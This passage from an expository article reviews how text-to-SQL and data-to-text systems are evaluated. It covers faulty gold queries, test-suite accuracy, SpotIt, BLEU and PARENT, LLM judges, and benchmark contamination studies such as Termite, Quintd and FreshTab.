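Another problem with Spider 2.0 is that some of its databases are live, so a correct gold answer can become wrong when the data change. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* presents a modified version without the affected questions. BIRD also now exists in several corrected versions, from its own makers, from Arcwise and from research groups that needed cleaner data for their experiments. For example, *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a correction of the development data, made because faulty gold queries caused valid answers to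 be marked wrong. Two scores on "BIRD" may therefore come from different questions with different answers, and readers can compare them only if the papers specify the version.

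## Whether the scoring methods measure meaning

A score can be wrong even when every gold query and reference text is right, because the usual scoring programs measure meaning only indirectly. To test whether a system's query means the same as the gold query, they compare the wording of the two queries or their results on one database. They check whether a generated text states the facts in the input by comparing its words with those of a reference text.

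### Three queries for one question

Suppose a database has a table called `people` with these rows:

| name | age |
|---|---|
| Amira | 41 |
| Ben | 36 |
| Carla | 29 |

The gold query for the question "Who is at least 34?" is `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34`. The next table compares it with two queries that differ only in the condition. The last column gives the results after adding a fourth person, Dan, who is 34.

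| Condition | Exact match | Result | Result with Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 34` (gold) | correct | Amira, Ben | Amira, Ben, Dan |
| `age > 33` | wrong | Amira, Ben | Amira, Ben, Dan |
| `age > 34` | wrong | Amira, Ben | Amira, Ben |

If ages are whole numbers, the second query returns the same people as the gold query on any database. Exact match counts it as wrong only because it is written differently. The third query misinterprets "at least", but execution accuracy on the original table counts it as correct because nobody in that table is 34.

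Two queries are especially likely to match by accident if both return nothing. Petit and Corro found that the faulty GeoQuery script lacked some of the functions that queries use and computed others incorrectly, so a gold query and a wrong query could both return nothing and count as a match. The script therefore slightly overstated accuracy.

### Running the queries on many databases

If one extra row can expose a mistake, a larger collection of databases should expose more. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, turned this idea into a score called test-suite accuracy. Their program prepares the databases in three steps:

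1. It makes "neighbors" of the gold query, each with one change, such as a different number, comparison or column, or a missing condition. Spider's gold queries have 94 neighbors on average.
2. It fills databases with random content that respects the column types and the links between tables. It also mixes in values from the gold query and close variants, so a query about age 34 is likely to meet people aged 33, 34 and 35.
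3. It keeps a database only if the gold query and some neighbor return different results on it, and no database kept so far had separated those two.

This leaves an average of 42 databases for each gold query. A system's query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the gold query on all of them. Running Spider's 1,034 gold queries on the whole collection takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with about one minute on the original databases.

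Spider's own databases failed to separate 5 percent of the neighbors from their gold queries. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1 percent remained unseparated, and most of those were equivalent to their gold queries. One non-equivalent neighbor selected dogs no older than average, while its gold query selected dogs younger than average. Only a database with a dog of exactly average age can separate the two, and random data will rarely include such a dog.

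Zhong and colleagues then used test-suite accuracy as the standard for judging the older scores on queries from 21 systems. The figures are percentages.

| Score | Mistake | Average system | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution on one database | Accepts a wrong query | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Exact match | Rejects an equivalent query | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Exact match | Accepts a wrong query | 0.5 | 2.0 |

On Spider's hardest questions, checking queries by running them on one database accepted wrong queries 11 percent of the time on average. The resulting ranking of systems still correlated with the test suite's ranking at 0.98 over all questions and 0.82 over the hardest. Testing on one database therefore inflated the systems' scores more than it distorted their ranking. Exact match was less reliable for comparing systems of similar quality. It scored one good system eight points too low and ranked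 five worse systems above it.

These figures use a corrected version of exact match. Spider's official script sensibly ignored the order of conditions, but a bug made it also ignore the conditions for joining tables. The script's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with test-suite accuracy, which rose to 0.91 when the bug was fixed. The script also didn't check values, such as an age of 34. To keep the comparison fair, Zhong and colleagues put the gold query's values into each system's query before running it, so a system that searched for the wrong age could still pass. They acknowledge that predicting values is crucial to the task.

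A manual check of 100 queries that the test suite had accepted and exact match had rejected found that all 100 were equivalent to the gold query. This is good evidence for the test suite, though it can't reveal wrong queries that both methods accepted.

Random databases can also break rules that hold in real data. In a real basketball database, the team with more points won, so a query can find the winner by comparing points or by looking in a column that records the winner. In a random database, the lower-scoring team may be recorded as the winner, so the two queries return different answers and the test suite marks a sensible query as wrong. It also marks a query as wrong if it answers "Who is the oldest person?" with a name and an age, which few users would mind.

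### Searching for a database that separates two queries

SpotIt, a tool that Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SpotIt*, searches for a suitable database instead of hoping that a random one will do. In the example about ages, it would start with a table of one row and an unknown age x. The gold query returns the row if x ≥ 34, and the wrong query returns it if x > 34. The two disagree if some x satisfies:

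`x ≥ 34 ∧ ¬(x > 34)`

The symbol ¬ means "not". A solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy such formulas, finds x = 34, which is Dan's row. For `age > 33`, no whole number produces a disagreement, so the queries are equivalent on every table with one row. SpotIt then tries two rows, then more, up to five. It needs a limit because no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always agree. When SpotIt finds a database on which the queries disagree, it runs both queries on it with ordinary database software to confirm the difference. Between 93 and 96 percent of the differences it found on BIRD passed this check.

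Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to queries from ten leading systems that BIRD's official test had marked correct, and the systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. When the researchers also tried each database it had found on the other systems' queries, accuracy fell by 10.2 to 14.3 points in total, and the top-ranked system dropped to fourth.

A difference between two queries doesn't show which one is wrong, so these results don't necessarily mean that about one answer in eight or more had passed by luck. The researchers examined 50 of the leading system's mismatches by hand and blamed the system's query in only 26 percent of them. The question was ambiguous in 10 percent, and most of the others had a faulty gold query. If the sample is representative, real errors account for about 3.5 points of the leader's 13.5-point fall. With only 50 cases, the true figure could be from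 about two to five points.

One of the faulty gold queries is supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels with `-` or `+-`, and the gold query has this condition:

`WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'`

An English speaker would read this as "neither of the two", but SQL doesn't apply the comparison to the second value. It treats `'+-'` as a separate condition, which is always false, so the gold query excludes only patients marked `-`. The system's query correctly excluded both groups. The two queries return the same date of birth on BIRD's database, so the official test accepted the system's query by accident, while SpotIt's stricter comparison wrongly rejected it. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the official test with queries that differed from the gold query. The researchers found problems with the gold query in 31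 of these and real mistakes by the systems in two.

Comparing a system's query more strictly with a wrong gold query can therefore make the score less accurate. SpotIt is probably more useful for finding bad gold queries than for ranking systems, at least on the current version of BIRD. The small databases it produces make the cause of a disagreement easy to see.

SpotIt can't analyse some features of SQL, and a query that it can't analyse still counts as correct if it passed the original test. This affected only about 3 to 6 percent of the queries on BIRD but about half of GPT-5's queries on the harder Spider 2.0, so the fall in GPT-5's accuracy there, from 42.2 to 36.3 percent, may be too small. SpotIt also follows BIRD's rule for comparing results, which ignores repeated rows and the order of rows, so a system that lists people from youngest to oldest when the question asks for the reverse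 would pass. Any method that uses the gold query as its standard would also pass a system that misreads a question in the same way as the annotator.

### How BLEU counts

Generated texts are harder to score because nobody can run them. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed comparing a translation with those of professional translators by counting shared word sequences. Researchers on data-to-text generation later adopted the score. With the usual settings it is:

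`BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)`

`BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)`

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in a reference text, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference text. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", an output of "the" repeated seven times therefore gets 2/7 for p₁. BP is a penalty for short outputs, c is the length of the output, and r is the length of the reference.

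Take a cheap Italian pub by the river called The Wrestlers, with this reference text: "The Wrestlers is a cheap Italian pub in the riverside area." One system makes a near-copy with a false fact:

"The Wrestlers is a cheap French pub in the riverside area."

Another system writes an accurate paraphrase:

"For cheap Italian food, try The Wrestlers, a pub in the riverside area."

Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the scores work out as follows:

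| | False near-copy | Accurate paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, p₁ | 10/11 | 10/13 |
| Pairs, p₂ | 8/10 | 6/12 |
| Sequences of three, p₃ | 6/9 | 3/11 |
| Sequences of four, p₄ | 4/8 | 2/10 |
| BP | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The false sentence gets nearly twice the score of the true one. "The Wrestlers, an inexpensive pub by the river, serves Italian food" shares no sequence of three words with the reference, so p₃ is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

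Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the matches in all the texts before calculating a score, and they expected it to agree with human judges only on average. They argued that an unlucky choice of words should matter little in the long run because every system is compared with the same references. In their own test, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human judges did.

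This argument assumes that the luck is evenly spread, but a fine-tuned model learns the favourite phrases of the people who wrote the references. This gives it an advantage over a template or a prompted model that a larger test set won't remove. Having several references for each input helps because they allow for more wordings, though no set will contain every good description. One human translator's BLEU score rose from 0.26 with two references to 0.35 with four.

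### Whether BLEU predicts human judgments

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He took his standard for judging them from medicine, where researchers sometimes evaluate an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood rather than by how long patients live. A German institute that assesses treatments accepts such substitute measures only if they correlate well with patient outcomes, so Reiter treated correlations below 0.70 as low.

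For machine translation, most correlations between systems' BLEU scores and human evaluations were above this threshold. For generation, the correlations were poor for both whole systems and individual texts. The weak correlations in the E2E challenge fit this pattern.

The results also varied a great deal between similar studies. In ten yearly contests, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for translating news from German to English, and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. Researchers therefore can't assume that BLEU will work in a new study because it worked in an earlier one. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people could do a task using the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

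Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for quick checks while people develop a translation system. He advised against using it outside translation, for single texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim. His search covered paper titles in one archive up to June 2017, so the systems are now old. Their age does little to strengthen the case for BLEU, since he also worried that it might be unfair to new kinds of system.

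### Looking at the input as well

The false near-copy scores well because BLEU is calculated without the input data. In 2019, Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues introduced PARENT, a score that compares a text with both the reference and the input data. They designed it for datasets like RotoWire, where the references don't match the data.

PARENT first measures precision. A word sequence gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. If it doesn't, it gets credit for the share of its words that occur in the input. In the example, "Italian food" is not in the reference, but it gets full credit if the entry contains `food[Italian]`, while "French" gets none. PARENT then measures recall, or how much of the relevant content the text includes. It checks this against the input and the parts of the reference that the input supports, so a system isn't penalized much for leaving out an injury that only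 the journalist knew about. The final score combines precision and recall, much as Smatch does for graphs.

PARENT is a clear improvement on BLEU, but the common version still matches words. If a text swaps the two names and so reverses who voiced whom, PARENT doesn't detect the error, because all the words are still in the input. It also gives no credit for "inexpensive" when both the input and the reference have "cheap". An invented detail and a harmless rewording can therefore lower the score by the same amount.

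### Six models and eight scores

In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (October 2026) compared these scores on six models that turned sets of RDF triples into English. They fine-tuned the large version of T5, by now an old model, and T5-Gemma2, for which they trained only a small set of added weights. They prompted the other four (GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4, Granite 4.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra) with instructions and three similar examples from the training data, and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

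When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini to generate text from the graph, it sometimes treated the markers between the parts of a triple as names and wrote about "Entity H". It also commented on its own answer. Detailed instructions stopped this, so a low score with the first prompt would have been weak evidence about whether the model could understand triples.

The tests were the 2017 and 2020 versions of WebNLG and a larger dataset, DART. Because DART includes WebNLG and E2E data, similar results on all three are not independent confirmations. The researchers calculated PARENT and seven other scores that use reference texts. Four of the seven, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and chrF++, count shared words or characters. The other three, BLEURT, BERTScore and BARTScore, use neural networks to estimate how similar two texts are, which should help with synonyms.

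T5 came first on nearly all the scores on WebNLG 2017 and DART, though Nemotron equalled it on some. On WebNLG 2020, Gemma 4 beat T5 on all eight scores, but the difference in BLEU was within the margin of error. Prompted models have caught up a great deal since an earlier study in which GPT-3, prompted without examples, had a BLEU score of 0.20 on WebNLG 2017. The four new models scored between 0.52 and 0.56.

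The researchers also used two LLM judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, which saw the triples and the output but no reference text. The judges didn't give an overall mark. For faithfulness, they answered three yes-or-no questions about each text:

- Does the input support every fact?
- Are all names and values correct?
- Are all relations correct, with none reversed?

For omissions, they checked whether the text described each triple. The table shows results on WebNLG 2017. The last two columns give the percentage of texts that failed at least one faithfulness question.

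| Model | BLEU | PARENT | Failed, DeepSeek | Failed, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.69 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.65 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.56 | 0.67 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Granite 4.2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.65 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

T5 scores highest of the six on BLEU and PARENT, but both judges rank it second worst. It also failed more often as the inputs grew. DeepSeek found faults in 8 percent of T5's texts for one or two triples and in 26 percent for four or more.

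The eight reference-based scores mostly agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.92, but their correlations with DeepSeek's faithfulness ratings were only 0.06 to 0.36. The agreement among the eight is limited evidence against DeepSeek's ratings, because all eight scores rely on the same reference texts and can easily share an error.

### What the judges missed

To check the judges' accuracy, one researcher labelled the faults in 220 texts that T5 and Nemotron had generated from the same 110 inputs. A second researcher reviewed these faults and any others that a judge had reported, and made the final decision on each.

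| Out of 110 texts each | T5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, according to people | 14 | 9 |
| Contradictions, or altered names and values | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 | 9 |
| Omissions | 11 | 1 |
| Unfaithful texts that DeepSeek found | 11 | 1 |
| Unfaithful texts that GLM found | 11 | 0 |
| False alarms by DeepSeek | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms by GLM | 3 | 2 |

(The paper's breakdown by type accounts for only 13 of T5's 14 unfaithful texts.)

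Unsupported elaboration means adding something plausible that the input doesn't state. The judges caught only one of the 12 texts with elaborations in the human-labelled sample. On the full test set they caught some, mainly where a model had made a relation more specific, for example by turning a county's "largest city" into its "county seat". They were much better at finding contradictions and altered names, of which DeepSeek found all ten and GLM found eight. They also found most of the omissions, and identified the same missing triples as the human annotator.

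The prompted model's advantage in faithfulness therefore came partly from which errors the judges could detect. By the human standard, the difference in how often the two models were unfaithful, 14 against 9, is too small to rule out chance. The models still weren't equally good, because T5 also left out facts in 11 texts, and getting a relation backwards is usually worse than calling a language "official" when the input gives it only as the country's language. Neither a count of faulty texts nor BLEU shows this difference in severity.

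GLM's reliability as a judge depended heavily on which model had written the texts. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 on T5's texts but −0.03, no better than chance, on Nemotron's. Researchers who had validated GLM only on T5's texts would have had good reason to trust it, but its scores for Nemotron's would have been almost useless. Using a second judge wouldn't have solved the problem, because both had the same weakness. LLM judges can also favour statements that are true in the real world over ones that are faithful to the input, as happened when the input was counterfactual.

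The human labels also have weaknesses. The second researcher saw the judges' explanations and may have been swayed by them, which would make the judges look better than they are. Nobody rechecked texts that both the first researcher and the judges had passed. Every figure in the table is also rather imprecise, because there were only 110 texts per model.

The judges may have found omissions so easily because they had a list of triples to go through, so each question was about a single fact. There is no such list for additions, so the judge has to notice that a phrase goes beyond the input. A natural remedy is to split the text into claims and check each one against the input.

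Other recent work also tries to score texts without comparing them to reference texts. In 2025, Rudali Huidrom and colleagues compared 29 reference-free scores with people's ratings of whether WebNLG texts agreed with their data. In 2026, Kun Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained a model to locate omitted, added and incorrect content, so that a low score comes with an indication of what went wrong. Eduardo Calò and colleagues used logic to analyze errors the same year, with both human and LLM annotators. A logical test suits the definition of faithfulness as truth in every situation that fits the input, because it does not accept statements that are merely plausible.

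### Checking statements by running code

For some statements, a program can do the checking. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open models write statements such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about small tables of made-up data. Such a sentence relates two sets, here the people over 70 (R) and the people who are self-employed or retired (S). It is true under this condition:

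`most(R, S) if and only if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|`

More than half of the members of R must also belong to S. In the table with Amira, Ben and Carla, "Most people are over 30" is true because two of the three are.

Each model then wrote a short Python function for every statement it had made. It could see the table's column names but not its contents, so it had to translate the sentence into a general test and couldn't write code to give a convenient answer. The researchers ran the functions on the tables. This is semantic parsing used to check generated text, with Python in place of SQL, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

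People checked the statements for 30 tables per model, about 2,400 statements in all, and agreed with the programs 91.2 percent of the time. Agreement was 97.5 percent for the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, and 79.7 percent for the smallest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Some programs treated "most" as "all" and reported a violation as soon as one person didn't fit. Others returned "false" for "X or Y" because one of the two was false. In at least eight cases, the program reported finding no violations but still returned "false".

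Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the programs rejected and 39 were false ones that they accepted. Eida and colleagues conclude that the programs' accuracy figures are lower bounds. That is correct for the overall totals, but mainly because about 80 percent of the statements were true. The programs' error rates were similar for both kinds of statement: they rejected about 9 percent of the true ones and accepted about 8 percent of the false ones. At the same error rates, they would overstate the accuracy of a model that wrote mostly false statements.

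A model that checks its own work may repeat its misunderstandings. If it takes "most" to mean "many" when it writes a sentence, it may do so again when it writes the test. Having a stronger model write all the tests would reduce this risk and make the four models easier to compare.

Even a perfect program would test only whether a statement is true of the table. "All the people over 90 are called Ben" is true of the table with Amira, Ben and Carla, because nobody in it is over 90. "Some people are under 50" is also true, although a reader would probably take it to mean that others are older. Code can't easily check a claim that doesn't correspond to any column, such as that a restaurant is charming. Claims like this are typical of the elaborations that the LLM judges missed.

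## Leaked test data and tests built to avoid it

Even a perfect scoring method can't show whether a system worked out an answer or had already seen it. Most benchmarks for the two tasks are public, and developers train language models on much of the public web, so there is a constant risk of contamination, meaning that the training data may include test questions and their gold queries.

### How test data get into training data

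Test data leak into training data most simply when people copy a dataset's files to code repositories and sites such as Hugging Face. Papers and tutorials also reprint examples. Researchers can leak data indirectly by pasting test examples into a chatbot whose maker trains later models on users' conversations. Slides from a 2024 talk at ÚFAL, a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, therefore warn against relying on a model's cutoff date, after which its training data supposedly end. Earlier work had documented indirect leaks for more than 200 datasets.

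A model may also have learned the underlying facts without seeing the test. WebNLG's triples come from DBpedia, a public database of general facts, and many of Spider's databases come from public sources. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that all the models it tested relied on memorized data when writing queries for Wikidata, a public database similar to DBpedia.

Leaked examples can resemble the test more or less closely. Suppose a test contains the question "What states border Texas?" Any of these could be in the training data:

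| Training example | Relation to the test question |
|---|---|
| "What states border Texas?" with the gold query | Exact copy |
| "Which states are next to Texas?" with the same query | Reworded copy |
| "What states border Missouri?" with its own query | Equivalent problem |

Developers can find most exact copies by searching the training data for long strings of characters or words from the test. This search easily misses the other two examples, though either would teach a model all it needs to answer the question.

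### An unpublished counterpart to Spider

*Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 had an advantage on Spider because its training data included Spider. For comparison, the paper introduced a new dataset called Termite, with 202 questions about 10 databases. These databases have about as many tables and columns as those in Spider's development data, and a similar share of abbreviated column names. A password keeps web crawlers from collecting Termite's files.

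They first tested GPT-3.5's knowledge of the databases by hiding a quarter of the column names in each table, removing all the rows, and asking the model to fill in the missing names. It restored 33 percent of the names in Spider and 13 percent in Termite. Some names are easy to guess, since a table of pets may well have a weight column, but the model restored every missing name in two Spider databases and never more than 44 percent in a Termite database. Results varied so much between databases that the average difference is barely statistically significant.

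Ranaldi and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 the questions and scored its queries with test-suite accuracy. In a second round, they removed the rows and the declarations that link the tables. They reasoned that a model could do without this information if it had memorized the database. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Spider, less information | Termite, less information |
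|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 74 | 91 | 62 |
| Medium | 77 | 67 | 73 | 64 |
| Hard | 49 | 28 | 49 | 23 |
| Extra hard | 31 | 31 | 29 | 29 |

The gap between the datasets is large for easy and hard questions. To test whether Termite was just more difficult, the study had ten people who knew SQL try to pick the correct query from three options for a sample of questions from each dataset. They were right 91 percent of the time on Spider and 94 percent on Termite. This suggests Termite isn't harder, but choosing a query is much easier than writing one, and a test on which people do this well could miss a real difference in difficulty.

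The second round is weaker evidence than it looks. Easy questions need only one table, so the 12-point fall on Termite's easy questions can't come from the missing links between tables. It may come from the missing rows, which show the format of the database's values. Termite has only about 50 easy questions, so 12 points are about six questions. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite, whereas contamination should make it fall more on Termite.

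GPT-3.5's lack of advantage on the hardest Spider questions is also odd, because memorized gold queries should help most where a model can't work out the answer, although long queries are also harder to memorize. The pattern fits familiarity with Spider's databases better than it fits memorized answers. Ranaldi and colleagues are probably right to conclude that contamination inflated GPT-3.5's scores, but their study can't show by how much. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and Spider has had more time to enter the training data of later models.

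### Soft contamination

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. These include reworded copies and equivalent problems. The researchers could search for them directly because they used Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public.

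Researchers searched a one-percent sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each passage and test item into a list of numbers reflecting its content, found the closest matches, and passed a selection to an LLM judge. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The researchers also applied filters that AI companies have described in publications, but no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

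The result for MBPP is less surprising than it sounds, because training data can contain solutions to its exercises even if nobody leaked the test. One exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which thousands of programmers have done.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, with equal gains on the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. On a related test with detective stories, accuracy stayed at about 28 percent. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning gains that extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. However, the detective test is a poor control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it both before and after the training.

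Semantic duplicates of logic puzzles, however, barely helped, and one version made the model worse. Duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on another set of programming exercises from 55 to 67 percent, so the model had learned something more general from them.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers used MBPP to estimate that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. Training on duplicates of half of MuSR at this rate raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in three models. But because 125 items were duplicated at once, one training example in twenty resembled a MuSR item. The researchers found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so ordinary training probably affects its scores much less.

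None of these benchmarks involves text-to-SQL, but Spider seems at least as exposed as MBPP. Tutorials are full of queries that count the rows in a table or find the largest value in a column. A language model that has seen many such queries is in much the same position as a parser on a question split, because it has already seen the query pattern even if the wording of the question is new. Keeping the test questions secret would not prevent this.

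Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that models that generalize poorly may still be useful if developers can cover all common tasks in training. A business analyst who asks ordinary questions, for example, would have little reason to care. Poor generalization matters when someone uses the score as evidence that a model can interpret questions unlike those in its training data.

### Texts about newly collected data

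Fresh tests are easier to build for generation, because new data appear every day and researchers don't need to write reference texts if they compare each output with its input. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, built Quintd, a program that downloads data from public services. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they collected 100 test inputs each for weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey games, health statistics, and Wikidata facts about people, places and other things.

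They prompted three open models with seven billion parameters each, and GPT-3.5, to write a short text that added nothing to the data. Crowd workers then marked errors word by word, using charts and other displays of the input. GPT-4 did the same from the raw data. There were four categories of error. If the input lists a phone in black, blue and grey with a 320 × 240 display, a text could go wrong in these ways:

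| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | The display is 320 × 320. |
| Not checkable | The phone comes from Finland. |
| Misleading | The phone is available in black. |
| Other | The data seem incomplete. |

The next table shows the percentage of texts with at least one error and the average number of errors per text.

| Model | Texts with errors, crowd workers | Texts with errors, GPT-4 | Errors per text, crowd workers | Errors per text, GPT-4 |
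|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86 | 94 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Mistral | 81 | 93 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Zephyr | 76 | 89 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61 | 76 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The texts were fluent despite their errors. Weather forecasts had the most errors, more than eight on average. In descriptions based on Wikidata, the models seldom contradicted the input but often added information that wasn't in it. In earlier trials, when the data gave no unit for a measurement such as wind speed, the models guessed one, and when the prompt included a sample text about something else, they copied names from it.

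GPT-4 and the crowd workers each marked about a fifth of all words as wrong, but only 6 percent of all words were marked by both. The correlation between their marks was 0.26 for single words and 0.93 for the average number of errors per subject. Two crowd workers who marked the same texts also disagreed about many words. The totals are therefore more reliable than individual marks.

These error rates are much higher than those for prompted models on WebNLG, but the difference can't be attributed to contamination, because the inputs were far longer and most tasks required the model to choose and summarize facts. A text with twenty statements also has many more chances to contain an error than a single sentence. Kasner and Dušek showed that small models of the time were unreliable on realistic data, whether or not leaked tests had inflated earlier scores.

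### Old and new tables

FreshTab, by Onderková and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of contamination. Each month it collects tables from Wikipedia pages that are new or cover recent events. The researchers used tables from February to May 2025, after the cutoff dates of the six open models they tested. One set of 100 tables had the same mix of subjects as an older benchmark, including 73 tables about sport, so a change of subject couldn't explain why a model did worse on this set than on the benchmark. Another set of 200 was divided evenly between sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

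Most models scored lower on the new tables under TAPEX, an automatic measure based on a program trained to judge whether a table supports a statement. But crowd workers who marked errors in the texts of four models found fewer errors on the new sport-heavy set than on the old benchmark. The TAPEX score had a correlation of only 0.11 with their judgments, so the lower scores are weak evidence that contamination had helped the models.

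The human result doesn't rule out contamination either. On the old tables, the models wrote more complex statements, such as how many episodes of a series had ratings above a certain level. On the new ones, they more often wrote simple facts, such as that France is in qualifying group D. Simple statements offer fewer opportunities for error. The models also misread the new tables in ways that were less common on the old ones. One table listed only the awards won by the film *Bird*, and a model concluded that *Bird* had won more awards than any other film at the festival.

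The mix of subjects had a clearer effect. Crowd workers found more errors on the set divided evenly among subjects than on the sport-heavy one, although both consisted of new tables. A benchmark dominated by sport can therefore make models look more accurate than they generally are, even if no test data has leaked.

### Newer models on the Quintd data

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested newer models on the same Quintd inputs. The table gives the average number of errors GPT-5.1 found per text. The last three rows are all for the small, 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

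| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Small Qwen3, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Small Qwen3, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Small Qwen3, trained on texts by a larger model | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

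GPT-4.1 averages 0.57 errors per text over the five subjects, compared with 2.4 for GPT-3.5 in the earlier study. That average means at most 57 percent of GPT-4.1's texts contain an error that the judge found, whereas GPT-4 found errors in 76 percent of GPT-3.5's texts. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain because the judges differ. Song and colleagues' human annotators agreed well about incorrect facts but poorly about which statements were misleading or impossible to check. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the best current models probably make even fewer errors.

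The fourth row shows how narrowly a model can learn from a benchmark. Fine-tuning on almost 40,000 WebNLG examples halved the small model's errors on Wikidata, which resembles WebNLG, but nearly tripled its errors on weather forecasts. Good results on WebNLG would have been a poor guide to how faithfully this model reports data. But the same training also reduced the 32-billion-parameter version's errors on weather forecasts, from 2.53 to 1.86.

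The model in the last row was trained on texts that a larger Qwen3 model had written about other inputs on the same five subjects. Its error rates are impressively low for its size, but they no longer measure how well it performs on unfamiliar data. The Quintd inputs had been public for more than a year when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, but they come without reference texts, so there were no official answers to memorize.

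### Text-to-SQL with workplace databases

In 2024, XLANG Lab instead made a new text-to-SQL test, Spider 2.0. It was also much closer to professional work, with 632 tasks on databases from real applications, some with more than 1,000 columns. In the full version, a system could explore the database, read documentation and edit a project's code before answering. Spider 2.0-Snow is a simpler version with 547 questions that each require only a query or its result.

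The annotators took queries from public tutorials and forums, so they rewrote them to prevent leakage. They changed details such as values or the answer format in 84 percent of cases, and the query's purpose in 42 percent. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a query with new values could still be a semantic duplicate of the original.

The next table compares Spider 2.0-Snow with its predecessors. Its last row gives the accuracy, in percent, of DAIL-SQL, a prompting method, with GPT-4o.

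| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns per database | 27 | 54 | 812 |
| Words and symbols per gold query | 19 | 31 | 162 |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o | 86.6 | 57.4 | 2.2 |

The best system at launch was an agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview and could run queries and react to the results. It completed 21.3 percent of the full set of tasks and 23.8 percent of Spider 2.0-Snow.

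These scores are now out of date. At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led XLANG Lab's ranking for Spider 2.0-Snow with 90.3 percent, ahead of one by AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.3 percent. The highest entry listed with its language model was Paytm's Prism Swarm, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored 82.6 percent.

Better language models are only part of the reason. Three systems in the ranking use Claude Sonnet 4 and score 25.8, 38.4 and 61.4 percent, so the difference must come from the software around the model, such as the parts that search for tables and check queries. The first system's low score alone would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't understand the questions.

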